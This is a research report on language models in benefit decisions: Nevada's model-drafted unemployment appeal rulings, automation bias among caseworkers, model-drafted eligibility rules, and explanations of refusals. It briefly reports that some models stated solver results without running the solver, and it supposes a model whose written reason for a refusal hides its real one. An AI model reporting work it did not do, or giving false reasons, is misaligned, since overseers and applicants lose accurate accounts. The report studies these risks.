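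A full review was hard to refuse after 93% of the findings in the first sample turned out to be wrong. If only 10% had been wrong, the review might never have started, because officials could have pointed out that most of the findings were right and left the others to be appealed. Lawyers such as Gray would also have had more trouble spotting a pattern.

If a bad instruction in the prompt had caused the errors, the agency could have searched for the cases that used that prompt. An unwritten tendency in the model, such as treating irregular work as suspicious, would have been harder to trace. Rerunning old files with one detail changed could have shown how often the tendency affected decisions, but the agency would still have had to examine individual cases before deciding whom to repay.

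People could also still have sued together over a shared procedure, because sending a notice to an old address is unfair whatever software wrote the notice. The judge who defined the group in Michigan's settlement wrote that every member's claim arose from the same "lack of due process" (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

If a language model had been used instead, lawyers would have had less to examine before the system started. Officials could describe averaging in a sentence, which a lawyer could compare with the statute, as happened in Australia in 2014. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that were literally true, the agency would have no written version of those rules to show a lawyer,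 who might have to base the first legal advice on decisions the system had already made.

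## Nevada's use of a language model in unemployment appeals

In Nevada, a language model now drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, the usual way to correct a wrongful refusal of benefits. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) hired Google to provide the system, which Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described in 2024 as the first of its kind in the country. An official called an appeals referee still holds the hearing and signs the ruling.

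In Nevada, the model takes over work from appeals referees, not from a rule engine. The referees never produced anything like a decision trace, but they had to work through the evidence before writing their reasons.

### From the hearing to the draft

Suppose Dana Reed loses a hotel job in Nevada for missing a shift, and DETR denies Reed unemployment benefits for misconduct. Reed appeals, and the referee hears Reed and the hotel manager over Zoom. The language model then receives the hearing transcript and both sides' documents. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.

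The referee signs the draft if they agree with it and otherwise revises it, in which case DETR investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could produce valuable data on errors, but they could also discourage disagreement, because a referee can finish the case without an inquiry by signing.

Google is not allowed to see information that identifies claimants or to use their data for other purposes. A committee was to check for bias and invented facts every week while the state adjusted the system, and every quarter once it was live. A fault that appeared just after a quarterly check could therefore affect three months of rulings before the next one. The contract also required the model to reach decisions that state workers judged correct in nine out of ten cases, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

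### When the system went live

State officials approved a $1 million contract in August 2024. By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

Accounts conflict on when Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) started using the system. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described it as already in use and said the model took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee another three to five to check it. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), DETR claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency, but gave no data. The entry also cited Department of Justice benchmarks for timeliness, although the Department of Labor sets the standards for unemployment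 appeals.

In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent reported that the tool would start work "in the coming weeks", after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. In some of DETR's tests on old appeals, the tool cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the appeal documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the department had fixed both problems.

The earlier descriptions may refer to trials. The system probably went live between March and September 3, 2026, when *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reported that DETR had begun using the technology for appeals. DETR does not seem to have published how many rulings the model has drafted, how many drafts referees changed, or how many rulings later proved wrong. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed the system's failures or looked for automation bias, the tendency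 to trust a machine's answer too much. Legislators plan to consider an AI oversight bill in the session beginning in February 2027.

### DETR's case for the system

DETR argues mainly that delay harms people who need money for rent and food. During the pandemic, weekly unemployment claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. The department could not easily hire enough referees to clear the backlog, because the job requires specialized legal knowledge. According to Stanfield, a hearing can last five hours and a complicated ruling can take up to a day to write.

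This is a good reason to prepare for the next surge in claims, but the system was not the main reason the backlog from the last one shrank. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that the backlog had already fallen below 5,000. Smart Cities Dive put it above 10,000 that summer, but by either figure most of the reduction came before the system went live.

The department also argues that the model makes rulings more consistent. Two referees might judge Reed's excuse differently, and Reed's income should not depend on which one is available. DETR could test this by giving several referees the same old files and running each file through the model several times. It would also need to check whether the consistent answers were right.

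The time savings depend on the type of appeal. In March 2026, DETR put drafting at five minutes and review at 10 to 30 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. A case that would otherwise take three hours could take 35 minutes with the tool, but one that would otherwise take 10 minutes would take at least 15.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save time only if the reviews were "very cursory". That is too strong, because a referee who has already decided a case can save hours of writing and legal research without neglecting the evidence. But the largest savings come in cases with many witnesses and documents, where there is the most for a draft to leave out.

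### What an appeal is for

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) explains what a hearing should give someone who depends on a public benefit. New York City could stop welfare payments after a review in which the recipient could submit a written statement but could not speak to the official who decided. A full hearing was available only afterward. The Court held that a hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who lost welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting. It set out several requirements:

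- The recipient must get timely notice of the reasons for ending the benefit.
- The recipient must be able to speak to the decision maker, present evidence and question opposing witnesses.
- The decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.
- The decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and should state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

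The ruling was about ending welfare payments, so it does not settle what Nevada owes someone appealing an unemployment decision. In a later case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest in efficiency. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, uses this test to argue that the speed of Nevada's system does not justify the risk. Driscoll also objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that a model is involved.

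The Court wanted reasons because they help show that the decision rests on the hearing. If a model writes the reasons from the transcript and a referee signs them, they may not show what persuaded the referee. The experiments on models' explanations suggest that the reasons may not show what led the model to its answer either.

Using a transcript also brings back the problem the Court saw in written statements, which it considered a "wholly unsatisfactory" basis for a decision when the question is whom to believe. The State of Nevada's job description for referees requires them to explain why they find one side's evidence more credible. The model has only the words of Reed and the manager, while the referee saw and heard them testify. The referee's presence is the best safeguard in Nevada's design, provided that the referee forms a view from the hearing and not from the draft.

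### Mistakes that a court may not correct

If the referee upholds the refusal, Reed can appeal to the state's Board of Review. The board can take new evidence, but under Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) 612.515 it is required to accept an appeal only if the referee changed DETR's original decision, so it could decline Reed's.

A court has less freedom to correct the facts. Under *NRS 612.530*, the board's factual findings are conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and the court can decide only questions of law. The Nevada Supreme Court applied this rule in *Neilsen vs. Nevada Employment Security Department* (2005) when it upheld a worker's right to benefits, so the rule can protect claimants who win before the board as well as agencies.

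Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warned in Gizmodo that a court might be unable to overturn a ruling based on a fact the model had invented. The wording of the statute suggests that this depends on the mistake:

| Mistake in Reed's ruling | Could a court correct it? |
|---|---|
| It applies the wrong law | Yes, this is a question of law |
| It relies on a written warning that nobody mentioned and no document shows | Probably, because no evidence supports it |
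| It finds that Reed never told the manager about the absence, but overlooks a screenshot of Reed's text message | Probably not, if the manager testified that Reed gave no notice |

The third mistake resembles a fault DETR found in its tests, when the tool did not use all the documents. It is easy for a referee to miss because everything in the draft comes from the hearing.

Courts defer on facts partly because the person who heard the witnesses can judge them better than someone reading the record later. That reason is weaker when a model drafts the findings from a transcript. Lawyers may also struggle to establish whether a mistake came from the model or the referee, unless DETR keeps the original draft and every edit.

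### An experiment with caseworkers

The referee's review is therefore the most important safeguard. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people in similar work judge a chatbot's advice, using 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance without looking anything up. The questions were based on mistakes that state agencies commonly make.

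A control group of 31 people worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some people and more often for others, up to 100%.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

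Even the weakest chatbots helped on average, which supports Nevada's decision to give staff a tool. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate, which the average doesn't show. Gosciak and colleagues compared results on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, which most people in the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

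The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, they got only 65% right even when the chatbot was always correct. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often. Telling staff to trust the tool less would probably have made them reject more correct suggestions too.

Nevada's referees should do better than the caseworkers in the experiment. The referees specialize in unemployment law, attend the hearing and can look up the sources. The caseworkers cover many programs, only 4% were very familiar with the material, and they spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question. However, a mistake can be harder to spot in a ruling several pages long than in a short suggestion. The experiment shows a risk that DETR should measure, but its results cannot predict how many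 wrong drafts Nevada's referees will sign.

One possible remedy is for DETR to tell referees which kinds of appeal the model most often gets wrong, though DETR would first have to identify them. Gosciak and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI tool improved people's accuracy only when they had a correct idea of how well it performed.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week chatbot trial in Los Angeles in which caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. Nevada's referees cannot use their tool less in the same way if every appeal comes with a draft.

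### How much review a draft needs

Whether the system improves rulings depends on how often referees are wrong without it, and DETR has not published that figure. If the model drafts 1,000 rulings and exactly meets the 90% requirement, 100 drafts are wrong. The table shows how many of those 100 errors referees would have to catch to match their own earlier accuracy, assuming they never introduce an error into a correct draft.

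| Referees' accuracy without the model | Wrong rulings without the model | Wrong drafts they must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 50 |
| 98% | 20 | 80 |

If referees were right 95% of the time without drafts, and wrong drafts cut their accuracy by two-thirds, as they did for caseworkers on the easy questions, referees would catch about 32 of the 100 wrong drafts. The state would then issue 68 wrong rulings instead of 50. If referees were right only 85% of the time without drafts, signing every draft unread would produce fewer wrong rulings than having referees decide without them.

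The 90% figure could also be too high if the state workers who judged the drafts trusted them too readily. Comparing the drafts with decisions by people who have not seen them would be safer.

The time needed for an adequate review depends on the length of the hearing, which varies widely. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces 45,000 words, which take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even with 30 minutes for review, the referee would therefore rely mostly on memory and notes. A 20-minute hearing takes about 12 minutes to read, so DETR's range of 10 to 30 minutes could be enough for a short case with few documents. Stanfield's three to five minutes would barely be enough to read the ruling and open the documents it cites, let alone look for evidence it left out.

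Independence from the draft probably matters as much as time. A referee could write down the outcome and main findings straight after the hearing, before seeing the draft. If the draft differed, the referee would have a reason to return to the evidence. DETR could also have a second referee decide a random sample of appeals without a draft, and add some deliberately wrong drafts to measure how many of them referees catch. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on Nevada's referees, but they address the weakness found in the caseworker experiment.

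Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility. Nevada's referees decide such questions. A compromise would be to use the model only for long cases, after the referee has recorded a decision. If recording the decision took five minutes, a three-hour case would still take about 40 minutes by DETR's figures, although carefully reviewing a long hearing would reduce the time saved. The shortest appeals would be quicker without the model.

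## Language models that read documents and draft rules while rules decide

Nevada's model drafts the whole ruling, so the referee has to check everything in it. Hybrid designs leave each decision to explicit rules and use the model only to read pay slips, letters and medical notes at intake, or to help write the rules before any case arrives. Both designs keep the decision trace. But a badly drafted rule harms everyone it covers, rather than one applicant at a time as a misread pay slip does.

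### From a pay slip to a decision

American agencies can verify income by accepting the applicant's own statement, checking data from other agencies or companies, or asking for documents, according to CBPP's *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP*. Only the last method requires reading documents, and software that does this is already on sale. Hyperscience offers food-assistance agencies a model that the company says reads more than 30 types of document, including handwritten ones (Mass Market Retailers' *Hypercell for SNAP brings next generation AI to state benefit systems*).

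A careful system would handle Dana Reed's pay slip in five steps:

1. The model extracts values into fixed fields, such as gross pay and how often the employer pays.
2. For each value, it records the page and the exact words it relied on. Ordinary software then checks that those words are on that page.
3. The system compares a confidence score with a threshold and sends doubtful values to a clerk.
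4. Reed sees the values and confirms or corrects them.
5. The rule engine applies the rules and produces a trace that includes the origin of each value.

Step 2 could have caught the mistake in Reed's original claim, because the clerk's figure of $3,400 appears nowhere on the bank statement. But even a model that detected the "funeral" label would need a field for it. If the agency copied its old form, which has a single box for savings, the model would have to leave the label out.

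### One misread pay period

Suppose Reed's employer pays $860.47 every two weeks. The slip is headed "Week ending 02/22/2026", and the model records the pay as weekly. Suppose also that Reed's allowance uses the federal food-assistance method for converting pay to a monthly figure. As listed by the State of Connecticut, it multiplies weekly pay by 4.3 and two-weekly pay by 2.15. Reed's true monthly income is 860.47 × 2.15 = $1,850, which is under the $2,000 limit. The system produces this record instead:

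| Step | Entry | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted values | Gross pay $860.47, paid weekly | The amount is right but the period is wrong |
| Source passage | Page 1, "Week ending 02/22/2026" | Yes, the slip contains these words |
| Confidence | 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90 | Yes, the score passes |
| Confirmation | Reed confirmed "gross pay $860.47" | Yes, this is what the slip shows |
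| Conversion | 860.47 × 4.3 = $3,700 | Yes, for weekly pay |
| R1 income limit | 3,700 ≤ 2,000, fail | Yes, the comparison is correct |
| R0 approve only if all pass | One fail, refuse | Yes, given the line above |

The rule engine's part of this record contains no errors, but the decision is wrong. The record even looks better supported than one with a figure typed by a clerk, because it cites a source and Reed's own confirmation.

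Simple checks outside the model could have caught the error. A slip listing 62 hours, for example, would be plausible for two weeks but doubtful for one. The agency could also have asked Reed to confirm "$860.47 every week, about $3,700 a month", and Reed would probably have noticed that this was double the real income.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. Someone who earns $940 twice a month has a monthly income of $1,880. If the model records that the person is paid every two weeks, the rules multiply the pay by 2.15 instead of 2. The income becomes $2,021, and the applicant loses the allowance for being $21 over the limit. Errors can also favor applicants. If the model records weekly pay as pay for two weeks, it halves the person's income, and the agency may later demand the money back.

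A confidence score helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a misleading heading can cause a mistake that gets a high score. Suppose an office receives 10,000 pay slips a month and the model misreads 200. The office sends the 1,000 lowest-scoring slips to clerks, and these include 140 of the misread ones. Checking all 1,000 takes the clerks 50 hours at three minutes each, and 60 wrong figures still reach the rule engine. An office can find out how many slips its model misreads, and how many of those its clerks never see, only by having people read a random sample of slips, including some with high scores.

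NACHC's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, written for Medicaid agencies by an association of community health centers, recommends most of these safeguards. Staff should see where each value came from and how uncertain it is, and applicants should be able to correct prefilled answers. If information is missing or contradictory, the system should pause, ask about it, or pass the case to a person, and never deny by default. Michigan's software instead treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

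The guide gives no measured error rates, and published ones for this kind of intake are hard to find. Agencies should probably require them in contracts. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that few firms can work with governments' old computer systems, so suppliers face little market pressure to perform well.

Medical notes are riskier for a model to read than pay slips. A doctor who writes "rule out osteoporosis" wants to test for the disease, but a model could record it as a diagnosis. NACHC advises agencies to use clinical records to find people who may be exempt from a requirement, but not as the only basis for a decision against someone. This is sensible because a missing diagnosis may only mean the record is incomplete.

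Using a model only to read documents avoids some of the problems that arise when a model decides. The agency can store the extracted values and rerun the rules on them even after the supplier withdraws the model. The source passages also help it correct errors. Once someone discovers the misleading heading, the agency can search for every slip headed "Week ending" that the model recorded as weekly and compare the hours.

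### Writing the rules before any case arrives

In the other design, the model is used only before Reed applies. It drafts rules from a statute or policy manual, people review and test them, and the agency puts the approved version into use. The rules then decide Reed's case without a model, so an official can read, date and replay them as in any other rule engine.

Governments were already turning laws into software without language models, a practice known as rules as code. In 2018, New Zealand began its Better Rules program and Denmark began requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Most such projects are still pilots and focus on precise rules such as tax calculations.

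The main reason to involve a language model is the cost of building and updating rule systems. Direct File, the US tax agency's filing system, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. Benefit rules also change often, and one state official described updating the code in old systems as "a scramble".

### What GPT-4o could draft

That official spoke to researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, who ran four experiments between June 2024 and February 2025. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, reports the results for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers used GPT-4o and older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

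In the first test, the models answered questions about eligibility without being given any documents. Answers to questions that required all of a program's conditions averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2 for completeness. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o official policy documents to summarize. Its answers were generally accurate but often incomplete. According to one of the worst, Georgia's conditions for food assistance include being aged 53 to 59 and already receiving food assistance.

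The third experiment came closest to drafting rules. The researchers wrote a template with fields such as the income limit for each family size, and GPT-4o filled in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income or asset limits right from memory. When software gave it relevant passages from the policy manuals, GPT-4o got everything right except one category in each state. The error in Georgia arose because the document collection lacked the passage on how long an approval lasts, and GPT-4o supplied a wrong value instead of leaving the field empty.

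Finally, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide who must register for work to receive food assistance in Georgia. The researchers tried three approaches:

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Short prompt with the policy text | The program could crash because it used a school-status value it had never asked for |
| Detailed instructions with the policy text | The best program, but only partly correct |
| Summary first, then an outline of the logic, then code | Errors accumulated and the program did not run |

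In the last approach, the outline exempted every caretaker, although the policy exempts only those who care for a young child or an incapacitated person. This kind of mistake is more dangerous than a crash because the program runs normally until a reviewer or a test case exposes the error.

In 2024, other researchers got better results using GPT-4o on Medicaid rules in Washington, North Dakota and South Carolina. The model first extracted the rules from the states' public web pages and then turned them into an eligibility calculator. The researchers ran each combination of settings five times and scored each calculator 2 if it needed no correction, 1 if someone could fix it in under three minutes, and 0 otherwise. The best settings averaged 2.0 for North Dakota and South Carolina and 1.8 for Washington. Each experiment cost between 7 and 23 cents.

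These results are less impressive than they look. The web pages already explained the rules in simple terms, and one of the researchers made all the corrections. Nobody compared the calculators' answers with the states' real decisions. Still, the study shows that a first draft can cost almost nothing, which leaves review as the main expense.

### Tax forms and the models of 2026

Newer models draft much better code. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had them turn US tax forms into programs. Forms suit this work because every calculated box has its own instruction, so each box can become a small function. The researchers ran the program on sample returns and had the model rewrite the functions for any boxes with wrong values. They then tested the result on separate returns written by accountants. For comparison, they asked some of the models to calculate returns directly.

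| Model | Calculates the return itself, with web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Revises the program after failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 85–95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 72.5–92.5% |

The figures are the share of 2025 returns with no errors, and the ranges cover two methods of revision. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored the programs on 40 returns and the direct answers on 50, so the comparison is approximate. The gap is still large enough to support having a model write the program once instead of doing the calculation for every taxpayer.

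On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5's program got only 35% of returns right with the researchers' own method of revision, mainly because one function miscalculated the refund. The error affected every taxpayer who was owed a refund, but a programmer could correct it for all of them by rewriting that function.

GPT-6's program for 2024 got all 51 test returns right. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The returns used only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take depending on the facts. Software can list the branches that no test has reached so that someone can write a test for each, but it can't produce such a list for a model that calculates returns directly.

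Besides testing, Han and colleagues compared 50 boxes from Claude Opus 5.5's program with code written by people. For each box, an AI tool looked for either a mathematical proof that the two versions always agree or an input on which they differ. It proved agreement for 43. Of the other seven, six were Claude's mistakes and one came from an error in the human code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount instead of $200,000. Reviewers therefore should not assume that the existing software is right when a draft disagrees with it.

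Benefit manuals are probably harder to translate than tax forms, because officials write tax forms for ordinary taxpayers and the forms need less interpretation than statutes. There is little comparable public evidence for insurance. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset built from real American health insurance policies, but the dataset is not public.

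### Checking California's notices against the law

Rules drafted by a model can also be used to check decisions made elsewhere. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a system that does this for food assistance in California, based on a 2025 thesis. It tests whether the reason in a county's notice could legally justify the county's decision, but does not decide who is eligible.

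The system starts with an ontology, which is a fixed vocabulary of legal concepts (such as "gross income" and "household size") and the relations between them. OpenAI's o1 model uses this vocabulary to translate each provision of the state's manual into a logical rule and stores it with its section number. The model also translates the reason given in the notice. A solver then checks whether the rules, the facts, the stated reason and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a small set of conflicting rules.

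In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's food assistance because his income was too high. He received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, and the system used a limit of $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the section on gross income.

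The thesis tested how reliably models could draft the rules. Four models succeeded in 0% to 7% of attempts with minimal instructions and in 73% to 93% with a detailed template, where o1 did best. But some of the reference answers used for scoring were wrong. One made anyone with a low enough income eligible, and another required applicants to live in the county where they applied. Given both rules, the solver would find a contradiction for every low-income applicant who applied outside their home county. A correct rule, like R0 in Reed's case, would approve people only if they met all the conditions.

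In the thesis, the solver agreed with the administrative judge in 42 of 43 appeals. It was worse at identifying which rule a faulty notice had broken, scoring from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

The 2026 paper describes a different test, in which the researchers took 50 real cases and created 50 contradictory ones by reversing the decisions. Yet it reports the same overall accuracy and scores as the thesis. An accuracy of 97.7% fits 42 out of 43 cases but is impossible with 100, so the figure probably belongs to the thesis. The reversal test is also easy, because "income too high" obviously cannot justify an approval.

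The system's most important limit is that it accepts the stated reason as the real one. A notice could pass if a language model refused Reed because of an irregular work history but wrote that savings were over the limit, or if a clerk had typed the wrong savings figure. The method can still catch notices that misstate the law, and it works whether a person, a rule engine or a language model made the decision.

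### "Good cause" and "medically necessary"

Some legal terms are open-textured: no list of conditions fully settles when they apply. For example, a person may keep a benefit despite missing a deadline if they had "good cause", and an insurer may only have to pay for "medically necessary" care. The British Nationality Act program handled "good character" by including it in its answer as a condition for an official to judge.

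Judgment can also matter where a rule looks purely mechanical. In one case in an appendix to the California thesis, Los Angeles County stopped a woman's food assistance in April 2019 because she had supposedly not completed a report. She appealed about eight months later, in December. The county asked for a dismissal because the deadline was 90 days, or 180 with good cause. Software that counted days would have dismissed the appeal. The presiding judge let it continue because the county's notice had not explained its reason specifically enough or cited the specific law. The county then rechecked and found that she had sent everything on time.

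One way for an agency using a hybrid design to handle such terms is to have the model replace "good cause" with a list of reasons, such as a hospital stay or a death in the family. Everyone can read the list, but it excludes good reasons that nobody thought of, and the model's draft may set policy without anyone noticing. Citron makes the same objection to programmers changing the law. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policies into rules, acknowledges that ambiguous or context-dependent wording may produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

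The intake model can also read the applicant's letter and enter "good cause: no" as a fact. The rule engine then refuses the application, and its trace shows that it tested that entry correctly. The model made the decisive judgment, but the record presents it as data. This is worse than the misread pay slip because a reviewer has no figure to compare with a document.

Wang and colleagues tested how models handle gaps in legal wording by asking them whether clauses in confidentiality agreements supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. One clause limited the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. This does not strictly prove that the information may be used only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

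When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly, it wrongly treated an open question as supported in 20% of all cases. When it translated the text into logic and a solver gave the answer, this fell to 4%. But for the other four models, using the solver was less accurate overall than answering directly, largely because the models translated the text badly. Some models also reported solver results without running the solver, so an agency should run the solver itself and keep the output. The two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples.

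### Sending the hard cases to a person

The usual answer is to have software decide the clear cases and send those involving open-textured terms to a person. This is the best available option, but it takes staff time. Suppose an office handles 20,000 renewals a month and 8% involve a claim of good cause. At 30 minutes each, those 1,600 cases take 800 hours, the work of about five full-time employees.

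The rule engine can reduce this number by running each case twice, once assuming good cause and once assuming none. If an applicant's income is over the limit either way, nobody has to judge the excuse. If this settles a quarter of the cases, 1,200 remain and the work falls to 600 hours.

The agency could also let the model grant good cause but leave refusals to a person. NACHC recommends something similar for Medicaid exemptions, with quick approval when the evidence is clear and human confirmation before any adverse decision. The same approach would suit decisions about medical necessity. Some approvals would be wrong, though, so states that must pay for their errors in food assistance have a financial reason to resist it.

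The delay harms applicants if their benefits stop while they wait. The man in San Diego kept receiving food assistance until his hearing, but he acknowledged that he might have to pay it back. NACHC warns that human review can itself become a bottleneck, and staff with a long queue may start accepting whatever the model suggests.

Sending a case to a person also does not record that person's reasoning. Reed's record should therefore label a finding on good cause as a judgment and include the official's name, reasons and evidence, so a reviewer does not mistake it for a fact like the date on a lease.

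## Language models that explain a rule engine's refusal

A family applies for public housing in the United States. It has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact bars the family, so a rule engine refuses the application. A language model explains the refusal but mentions only the assets. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, and the rule engine refuses it again because of the home.

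This case comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), which studies how well language models explain decisions made by explicit rules. The family is invented, but Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, did write an explanation that mentioned only the assets.

Everything in that explanation is true. It cites the right regulation and a rule that led to the refusal, so it would pass a test of faithfulness. It would also pass the solver that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used to check California's notices for consistency with the law.

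### When one true reason is enough

Arunkumar V calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation is recourse-valid if the person could turn the refusal into an approval by changing only facts that the explanation cites as reasons, while still asking for the same thing. If the rules bar a student from a Pell grant, applying for a loan instead does not count.

Let x be the applicant's file and D(x) the decision on it. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites, except any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if some file y matches x on every fact outside C and D(y) = approve.

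With only the two housing rules, a file can take four forms:

| Net assets | Suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Owned | Refuse |
| Under the limit | Owned | Refuse |
| Above the limit | Not owned | Refuse |
| Under the limit | Not owned | Approve |

The family starts in the top row. If the explanation cites only the assets or only the home, the family can change only that column and is refused again. It can reach the bottom row only if the explanation cites both.

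When rules overlap, an explanation that cites only one of them can be enough to show an applicant what to change. Suppose a benefit excludes full-time students who work less than 20 hours a week, and also excludes full-time students who live with their parents. If an applicant is refused under both rules, an explanation that cites only the rule about working hours still mentions full-time study, and switching to part-time study would satisfy both.

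In the general result, a "reason" is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal but would no longer be enough if any one of them were removed. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason.

To prove this, suppose the explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons. Even if the person changes every cited fact, that reason is still in the file, so the application still fails. Conversely, suppose no change to the cited facts leads to an approval. Then the uncited facts are enough for a refusal, so they contain a reason from which the explanation cites nothing.

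A single cited reason is therefore enough only if it shares a changeable fact with every other reason for the refusal. Arunkumar V does not claim this as new mathematics, since it restates a known result about logical explanations. An agency can use the result to work out from its rules alone which refusals need more than one reason.

### Seven sets of rules

The study tested this on seven rule systems. Three are simplified versions of American rules for food assistance (for a person living alone), public housing and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. Each rule system uses 5 to 10 facts, few enough for software to list every combination and calculate the reasons for every refusal.

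In six of the seven systems, no single reason would have been enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. In the seventh, any one reason was enough because the reasons shared a fact, as the proof predicts.

Most possible refusals under the benefit rules had several reasons. This was true of 2,204 of the 2,292 for public housing, 3,246 of 3,428 for student aid and 2,176 of 3,108 for food assistance. But these counts treat every combination of facts as equally likely, and a real benefits office probably sees far more applicants whose income is slightly too high than applicants who fail five rules.

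### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar V drew 420 refusals, 60 from each of seven systems, with half of each 60 having one reason and half having several. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. In the standard version of the task, a model received the rules, the file and the decision, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log.

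One of the 20 models, Qwen3-14B, then listed the facts cited in each explanation, including its own. Software calculated whether changing those facts could lead to an approval. One person also labeled 200 of the explanations by hand, and these labels gave the same verdict in 95% of cases. Labels from several people would be stronger evidence, but the large differences between models are unlikely to come from mistakes in listing the facts.

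When a refusal had several reasons, five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97%, and 11 smaller models in 23% to 70%. The smaller models usually cited a true reason. For public housing, 99% of their explanations cited a rule that had led to the refusal, but only 20% gave recourse.

Performance fell as the number of reasons grew:

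| Reasons for the refusal | Facts to change, on average | Smaller open models | Four open models with reasoning turned on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row covers only 34 refusals, so its figures are approximate. The fall is expected, because an explanation fails if it completely misses even one reason.

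Models also need to see the rules. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, gave recourse in 97% of cases when it had the rules and 58% when it didn't. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. An agency that gave a chatbot only its decisions and the applicants' files would be asking it to guess, just as Geng and colleagues asked models to infer the reasons behind a credit score.

### Checks that ask the wrong question

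An agency might check a model's letters by asking whether the reasons in them are correct. One way to test this check is to pair a random explanation that gives recourse with one that does not, and count how often the check scores the first one higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the smaller models had cited a true reason scored 93% at telling good explanations from bad ones. The same check was useless for refusals with several reasons, scoring 49% across all 20 models, because the good and bad explanations both cited true reasons.

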